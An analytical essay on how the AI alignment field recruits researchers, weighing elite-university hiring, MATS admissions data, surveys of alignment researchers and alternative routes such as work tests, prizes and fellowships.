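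*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead locates the weakness in models' concrete approaches. It gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models found the broad directions that researchers took but rarely the specific approaches. This scoring rewards conformity, since an idea better than anyone in the field had would not count as a match. But experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them also gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared. Models seem usually to be wrong when they depart from what researchers in the field are doing. However, the reviewers belong to the same research communities and might have been just as hard on a human outsider.

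AI models can be very good at solving problems and still have poor judgement. Hall and Myers note that AI is quickly settling extremely difficult open questions in mathematics. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted.

This weakens part of Wentworth's case for physicists. In 2024 someone who knew a lot of applied mathematics could borrow tools that others didn't have. Now a researcher who suspects that her problem resembles one in statistical physics can ask a model to work out the details. She still needs enough physics to suspect the resemblance and to notice when the model's answer is irrelevant, but perhaps not as much as a postdoc has.

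### Does automation make original people more valuable?

A simple argument that alignment needs unconventional researchers is that skill at choosing research directions becomes more valuable as AI takes over other work. If one person on a team chooses the direction and nine carry out experiments, and AI takes over the experiments, all ten could explore different directions, provided they are good at choosing them. Frmsaul expects something like this, with people free to model threats, design new measurements and interpret surprising results.

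However, cheap experiments can also replace judgement. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and a researcher with good judgement can raise that to one in five. If each trial takes a month of someone's time and costs $15,000, a success costs $300,000 without good judgement and $75,000 with it, so good judgement saves $225,000 per success. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour, or less than $10 for each method tried, excluding the cost of the computer that trained the model. At $10 a trial, good judgement saves $150 per success, so it is cheaper to try everything.

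That only works if people can tell which of the 20 ideas succeeded. Automation should therefore make good judgement less valuable on problems with a reliable test and more valuable on problems without one. Inventing a reliable test may be most valuable of all, because it lets the agents start on a problem that lacked one.

MATS found that experienced engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while junior ones often accept it uncritically. If something similar happens in research, the field will need people who check a plausible, well-written result before believing it. These people need not be eccentric. Checking takes independence, but it also takes patience with tedious detail, which conscientious people have plenty of. Someone brilliant at generating new ideas might be worse at it than a careful student who is not easily impressed.

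The gap in judgement may also be temporary. Baig and colleagues think future models could close it. A recruiter who starts training connectors today is betting that people will still choose research directions better than models do several years from now, when the recruits are ready.

Such people are also hard to find. A commenter on *Abstract advice* pointed out that the potential to do this kind of work is as hard to see as the work's results, perhaps even for the person who has it. Many people believe they are good at big ideas, and most of them are wrong. A newcomer would have to prove herself through years of more conventional research, which a mature scientist from another field is unlikely to want to do. TsviBT had suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, but wasn't sure that it had worked for many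 of them. TsviBT guessed that people with jobs in the field adopt their employer's opinions.

The obvious test is to pay newcomers to investigate independently for one to four years, which TsviBT admits is expensive. If each costs $100,000 a year for two years and one in 50 does something important, each success costs $10 million. Whether that is a good price depends on how important the result is and whether anyone would recognise it. A funder who can't judge the work after two years will have spent the money without finding out who succeeded.

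## What has the AI safety field learned from its own recruiting?

Many of AI safety's early researchers and much of its money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its student groups concentrated on elite colleges. Members have argued for years about whether that was wise, but they have kept few records of how their recruits turned out.

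### The argument over elitism

In 2022 some organisers in the movement defended hiring from elite universities and companies. They thought these institutions favour ambition, academic ability and self-discipline, but agreed with critics that the same institutions ignore or even select against altruism, critical thinking and a willingness to take risks. The organisers still wanted to use elite institutions to find senior staff and founders of new organisations, but thought a famous university mattered much less for interns and junior engineers.

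One reply reversed this advice. An employer choosing an intern has little to go on, so an admissions office's judgement is worth something, but a candidate for a senior job has years of work to show and former colleagues who can describe it. The reply is more convincing than the advice, because a university's name is most useful when there is no better evidence. It also implies that a field hiring mostly students will depend on university names more than one hiring experienced scientists.

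The organisers also counted financial security as an advantage of elite recruits, since jobs in the movement are often unstable and people with savings can more easily take them. A critic answered that people who fund their own projects skip a useful check, because a grant applicant has to convince at least one other person that the project is worth funding.

A psychology professor who had taught effective altruism at an American state university drew on that experience to defend selecting for intelligence. He estimated that only three to five of about 80 students could have competed for the movement's research jobs, and that most of those had IQs above 135. But he guessed their IQs largely from their work and contributions in class, and a teacher may overestimate the intelligence of students who take easily to his ideas. He also thought recruiters should look beyond the most famous universities,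 since Harvard has only about 7,000 undergraduates and the University of Texas at Austin has 41,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had written a much warmer account of elites in *Competent Elites* (2008). As a young man he assumed that executives rose by charm and flattery. Then he went to a private gathering where about half the guests were chief executives, and found them quicker, more sensible and "happier and more alive" than other people. He was especially impressed by Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who had criticised a weak analogy between immune systems and defences against nanotechnology before Yudkowsky could. He wrote that people had to be at about Jurvetson's level before they routinely told him interesting things he hadn't heard.

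Yudkowsky was describing people who had already succeeded as adults, so his account is weak evidence about eighteen-year-olds with good applications. He called his sample "incredibly cherry-picked", because the hosts were the kind of people who would invite him. Commenters added that chief executives get their jobs partly by seeming impressive, and asked what evidence there was besides his impressions.

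Yudkowsky thought the roboticist Rodney Brooks's approach to AI was dreadful, but after hearing him speak he was convinced that Brooks was intelligent and original. He couldn't say exactly why. He deserves credit for admiring someone he disagreed with, but his account should worry anyone who relies on interviews, because an interviewer who can't explain what impressed him may have been responding to the delivery.

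### Ten thousand applicants

The debate produced one piece of hiring evidence. A leader of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, said he had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 positions. He had noticed no connection between an elite background and doing well on test tasks, getting hired or succeeding in the job. He hadn't analysed this formally, because Rethink Priorities didn't collect the data.

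Another participant, who had seen some of the hiring rounds, was surprised. Five of the 12 people on the team that worked on the long-term future had been to Yale, Oxford, Cambridge or Chicago. The leader then counted his research and executive staff and found that 13 of 41 had studied or done postdoctoral work at one of the world's top 25 universities. Among managers, it was 5 of 12.

These numbers can't settle the argument, because nobody knows how many of the applicants had been to such universities. If the 41 staff represent the people Rethink Priorities hired, the same count is consistent with very different conclusions:

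| Share of applicants from top-25 universities | Their chance of getting hired, compared with other applicants |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 4 times as high |
| 22% | About 1.6 times as high |
| 32% | The same |
| 50% | About half as high |

The 22 percent row is the best available guess. It comes from a 2019 survey of effective altruists, in which that share of respondents had attended a top-20 university. But the survey used a slightly different list of universities and didn't cover Rethink Priorities' applicants. Even if 22 percent were right, an employer who ignored universities would, by chance, end up with 13 or more people from top-20 universities among 41 about one time in ten.

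Knowing the applicants' universities wouldn't solve the sorting problem, because Oxford graduates who apply to a small research charity may differ from most of their classmates. The ability to do Rethink Priorities' work is also unusually easy to test. A candidate can build a small cost-effectiveness model in an afternoon, and the result shows quite well whether she could build a large one. It is harder to design a short test that shows how well she would do in five years of confused theoretical work.

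### What MATS can predict

MATS has much better data. MATS (2026) compares admissions records from five cohorts with what happened afterwards. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened them and scored their materials, the best of them applied to particular research groups, and each group ranked the people it wanted. About 120 applicants received offers. University prestige is not among the paper's main findings, so even these records don't directly answer the critics' question.

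MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* shows how hard it is to recognise good researchers from an application. It compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings of them. In three successive cohorts, the applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. The true figures are probably lower, because each comparison used only 55 to 67 fellows. With 55 people, seven useless measures would appear to explain about 13 percent of the variation by chance.

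A standard coding test was the most disappointing measure. MATS found that it predicted fairly well who got into the programme but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. A critic of elite education might cite this result, since good students are supposed to be best at solving set problems quickly and accurately.

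But the ratings cover only people who got in, so Berkson's paradox could be hiding a real benefit. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* hints at one. It describes 14 applicants who missed the usual cut but reached the last stage because their coding scores were in the top tenth. Research groups ranked five of them, or 36 percent, compared with 19 percent of all applicants for experimental research at that stage. With only 14 people, the difference could easily be luck.

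The mentors' ratings are also an odd standard for finding original researchers, since they cover only domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS found that a single factor explained 60 to 70 percent of the variation across the four ratings, and attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is pleased with a fellow rates her higher on everything. A fellow who spent the programme arguing that her mentor's project was misconceived might get four low ratings, even if she was right.

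### Agreeing with the reference answer

AI safety also has its own filters, which apply wherever a candidate went to college. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that MATS applicants rank a list of AI risks and receive a score from 0 to 100 for how well their order matches a reference order. The score is meant to find people who are working on AI safety for the right reasons. MATS considers it an effective screen that takes few resources, but warns against trusting it blindly.

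This is the closest the field's recruiting comes to testing conformity directly. An applicant who has thought hard about the risks and concluded that the field has its priorities wrong will lose points, and so will one who has barely thought about them. The second group is probably far larger, which would explain why the score is useful. But a newcomer who followed TsviBT's advice to doubt borrowed beliefs might do worse on the application. Asking applicants to justify their rankings, and scoring the justifications, would separate the two groups better but take reviewers more time.

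Referees may be an even stronger filter. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that research groups ranked 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 percent of the rest. Some of this advantage must be deserved, since people who have worked in the field know more about it and their referees have seen them do research. But only 250 of the 2,203 applicants had such a referee, and someone who has never met an AI safety researcher can't get one.

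Organisations have practical reasons for preferring people they know. Senior researchers can supervise only a few juniors, so they look for recruits who need little help, and they learn more from a trusted colleague's recommendation than from a CV. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team. He said he has to start from nothing with an unknown applicant, and that "it's just so much easier" with someone he already knows.

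Relying on personal recommendations can reproduce a college's admissions filter even if recruiters ignore where candidates studied. If students encounter the field mainly through groups at elite colleges, most of the people researchers already know and can recommend will come from those colleges.

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* argues that the student groups also filter who joins. It tells the stories of five people who stayed out of effective altruism or joined late. One had known about the ideas for years, but the university group's offer of walks and career advice reminded them of a student religious society. Another raised objections in the first session of an introductory course. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and then built on the claims he had disputed. Some organisers read their introductory talks from scripts and recorded their conversations with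 students in a database meant for tracking customers.

According to the post, the problem comes from how groups measure success. Organisers can count committed members at the end of the year, but they rarely learn why a sceptic left. A student who would like to be told what to do with his life is quick to recruit and may soon be recruiting others, while a student who tests each argument takes much longer. Small differences at each step of recruitment would build up. If each of three steps keeps 80 percent of the easily persuaded and 60 percent of the sceptics, a group that starts with equal numbers of both ends up with about 30 percent sceptics.

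These are five stories, mostly about one person's friends, and people who dislike scripted speeches are not always original thinkers. *Bad Omens* also partly exempts AI safety, accepting that one person who works on it is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who only approve of it. The loss could still be serious, because when leaders of the movement listed the talents it lacked, the ability to work out what matters most came third, ahead of technical expertise in AI. People with that ability seem likely to find flaws in an introductory talk.

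Recruits join a small, closely connected field. Transformer reports that many organisations depend on a few donors connected to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people need the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and rediscover existing methods. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

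The field's early members had good reason to ignore outsiders, most of whom thought the subject wasn't worth studying. But a group that was right to ignore outsiders about one big question may start ignoring them about everything else, and new recruits can mistake this habit for independent thinking.

### What alignment researchers are like

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gives the most direct evidence about the people who have passed these filters. AE Studio is a software consultancy that spends some of its profits on neglected approaches to alignment. In early 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered its survey, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and many small organisations.

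They scored higher than the general population on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, and about average on agreeableness. Their openness doesn't suggest a group of conformists, but fewer than 15 percent had a strong taste for risk. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to danger attracts people to the field and may then stop them from doing bold work.

Neither finding has an adequate comparison group. Most alignment researchers are graduates with technical training, and they may be no more open than physicists or biologists. The risk figure has no comparison group. AE Studio also found its participants by posting on forums, so people who enjoy answering questionnaires about themselves are probably overrepresented. Its parallel survey of effective altruists found more extraversion and neuroticism than a 2018 survey of the same movement, which suggests that such results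 depend a good deal on who answers and how the questions are asked.

Another part of the survey is more relevant to deference. AE Studio asked respondents for their own opinions and then for their guesses about what the field believed. Most did not expect AI to match human abilities in general within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, but most did not.

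Many respondents held opinions that they believed were unusual. This is mildly encouraging, because people who simply adopted what they thought was the consensus would not have answered this way. But respondents could hardly have misjudged one another so badly if everyone had been speaking freely, so some were probably keeping their doubts private.

Their guesses about one another's views on research were accurate. They were most hopeful about the most popular approaches, interpretability and evaluating models, and least hopeful about theory. Yet they generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment and that existing projects covered too few of the plausible approaches. In written comments, some complained that the community was small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few thinkers, and that its emphasis on intelligence might make it overlook creativity.

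### When joining was the test

The best defence of the field's early recruiting is the sorting effect, since joining an obscure field was itself a test of independence. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A computer science student who joined in those years risked her professors' good opinion for work that few employers wanted.

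This sorting argument is fairly strong for people who found the field alone, but many joined with friends. A student whose closest friends all belonged to the local group might have joined to stay close to them. Joining an obscure field was therefore better evidence of independence from professors than from friends.

However useful the test once was, it is much less useful now. Transformer reported that by late 2025, applications to MATS had grown about 20-fold in three years and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Safety researchers at AI companies earn far more than doctoral students. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. The share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20 percent in the sixth cohort to 28 percent in the ninth. The field now attracts more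 people who have done well by conventional standards.

A simple calculation shows how prestige could weaken the test. Suppose there are 10,000 able graduates, of whom 2,000 are unusually independent. While the field is obscure, 5 percent of the independent graduates and 1 percent of the others apply, which gives 100 independent applicants and 80 others. Once the field becomes fashionable, 5 percent of the others apply too, which raises their number to 400. There are still 100 independent applicants, but their share has fallen from 56 percent to 20 percent. A programme with 50 places that can't tell the two groups apart would admit about 28 independent people while the field is obscure and 10 once it is fashionable.

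Better pay could also attract independent people who couldn't afford to join when the work was badly paid, which would make the fall smaller. Recruiters can also look for choices that still require a sacrifice. Working on alignment theory when most colleagues think it unpromising, or leaving a well-paid job to test an idea, is roughly as good a sign of independence as joining the field used to be. But someone who does this may just be stubborn, so a recruiter would still have to read their work.

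### Other ways of finding people

Work tests are the obvious alternative to credentials, and MATS has tried one for research taste, in which applicants read about a hypothetical research direction and evaluate it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 people took the test for the summer 2026 cohort. Research groups ranked 47 percent of those in the top category and 12 percent of those in the bottom one. A randomly chosen ranked applicant has a better test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 percent of the time.

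That is only a little better than a coin toss, but the main application score did no better among the same people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that the rest of the application doesn't, and using both should work better than using either alone. However, the result shows only whom mentors wanted. The fellows had barely started when MATS did the analysis, so nobody yet knows whether the test predicts good research.

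AI has created another problem for such tests. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and they scored 64 on average, the same as applicants in the top category. Research groups ranked only three of them. But if MATS hadn't caught them, they would have appeared to have the best judgement in the pool.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, chooses his MATS fellows through a separate process in which applicants do a small research project. This is very close to what Hooton wanted employers to do. Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also went through the central selection, and MATS reports that 14 of them scored below its cutoff. Eight of those 14 were still on somebody's list, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed. Nanda may have chosen some of the eight himself, so this doesn't prove the central score wrong, but it does show that an expert who has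 seen someone's work can think very highly of her even when a central process would reject her.

Other programmes have searched for unusual people more deliberately. In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a three-month incubator at Conjecture, an AI company in London. He chose five people, hoping they would develop research agendas very different from the existing ones. He later said the programme had fallen short of that aim, and there was no second cohort. Five people are far too few to show that the idea was bad. If one unusual thinker in 20 eventually produces an important agenda, a group of five will include no such person about three times out of four. Three months is also a short time in which to judge them.

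PIBBSS, a fellowship that also began in 2022, looks for originality in other disciplines. It pairs researchers from subjects such as biology, economics and philosophy with mentors in AI safety, and its first cohort had about 20 fellows. Many fellows have conventional academic careers, but an idea that is ordinary in ecology may be new to someone who studies language models. PIBBSS therefore doesn't have to judge whether an individual is original. The main risk is that a fellow will spend the summer developing an analogy that specialists in either subject could have identified as wrong.

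Open prizes allow judges to assess an idea without considering who proposed it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each, with smaller awards for 24 more, for a total of $274,000. None solved the problem, but the centre saw nearly 200 people attempt a hard problem that it understood well, for less than the cost of employing a few researchers for a year. A prize like this needs a clear problem and judges who can recognise a good answer. It also pays people only after they have done the work, which favours those with savings and spare time.

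Public writing is an even easier way to assess candidates. Anyone can post an argument on LessWrong, and a recruiter can read years of someone's thinking without asking where she studied. But writing well doesn't prove research ability, and some of the researchers in AE Studio's survey worried that the field rewards good communication over real progress. Community members also decide which posts get attention, so a post that annoys them may go unnoticed even if it is right.

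The best-known fellowship for dropouts, run by the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, lies outside the field. Since 2011 it has chosen a small group of young people each year and given each of them $100,000 or more to leave or skip university and work on their own projects. Chris Olah, who did much to establish interpretability research and later co-founded Anthropic, was an early fellow and has no degree. His career shows that requiring a degree could exclude one of the field's most original researchers. It doesn't show that dropouts in general are a good group to recruit from, because the foundation chose people who were already remarkable, and nobody has compared them with the applicants it turned down. MATS also gets few applicants who have never been to college, about 2 percent in its sixth to ninth cohorts.

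All these routes are harder to use when the work takes years to show results, and even ordinary papers take longer than a short fellowship. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 12 of 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had published something after about six months. In the sixth cohort and its extension, 57 of 75 had published after about two years. A funder who checked at six months would have missed most of the people who were going to publish.

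In MATS's eighth and ninth cohorts, the best single predictor of later publication was the score reviewers gave an applicant's earlier publications. MATS sensibly recommends keeping this score, but it favours people who have already chosen problems that yield papers quickly. In Wentworth's account, funders already reward these people too much.

Longer grants with no results due in the first two years would protect slow work, but funders would have to make nearly the whole decision before there was any work to judge. So many would probably rely on a referee they knew or a university they had heard of.
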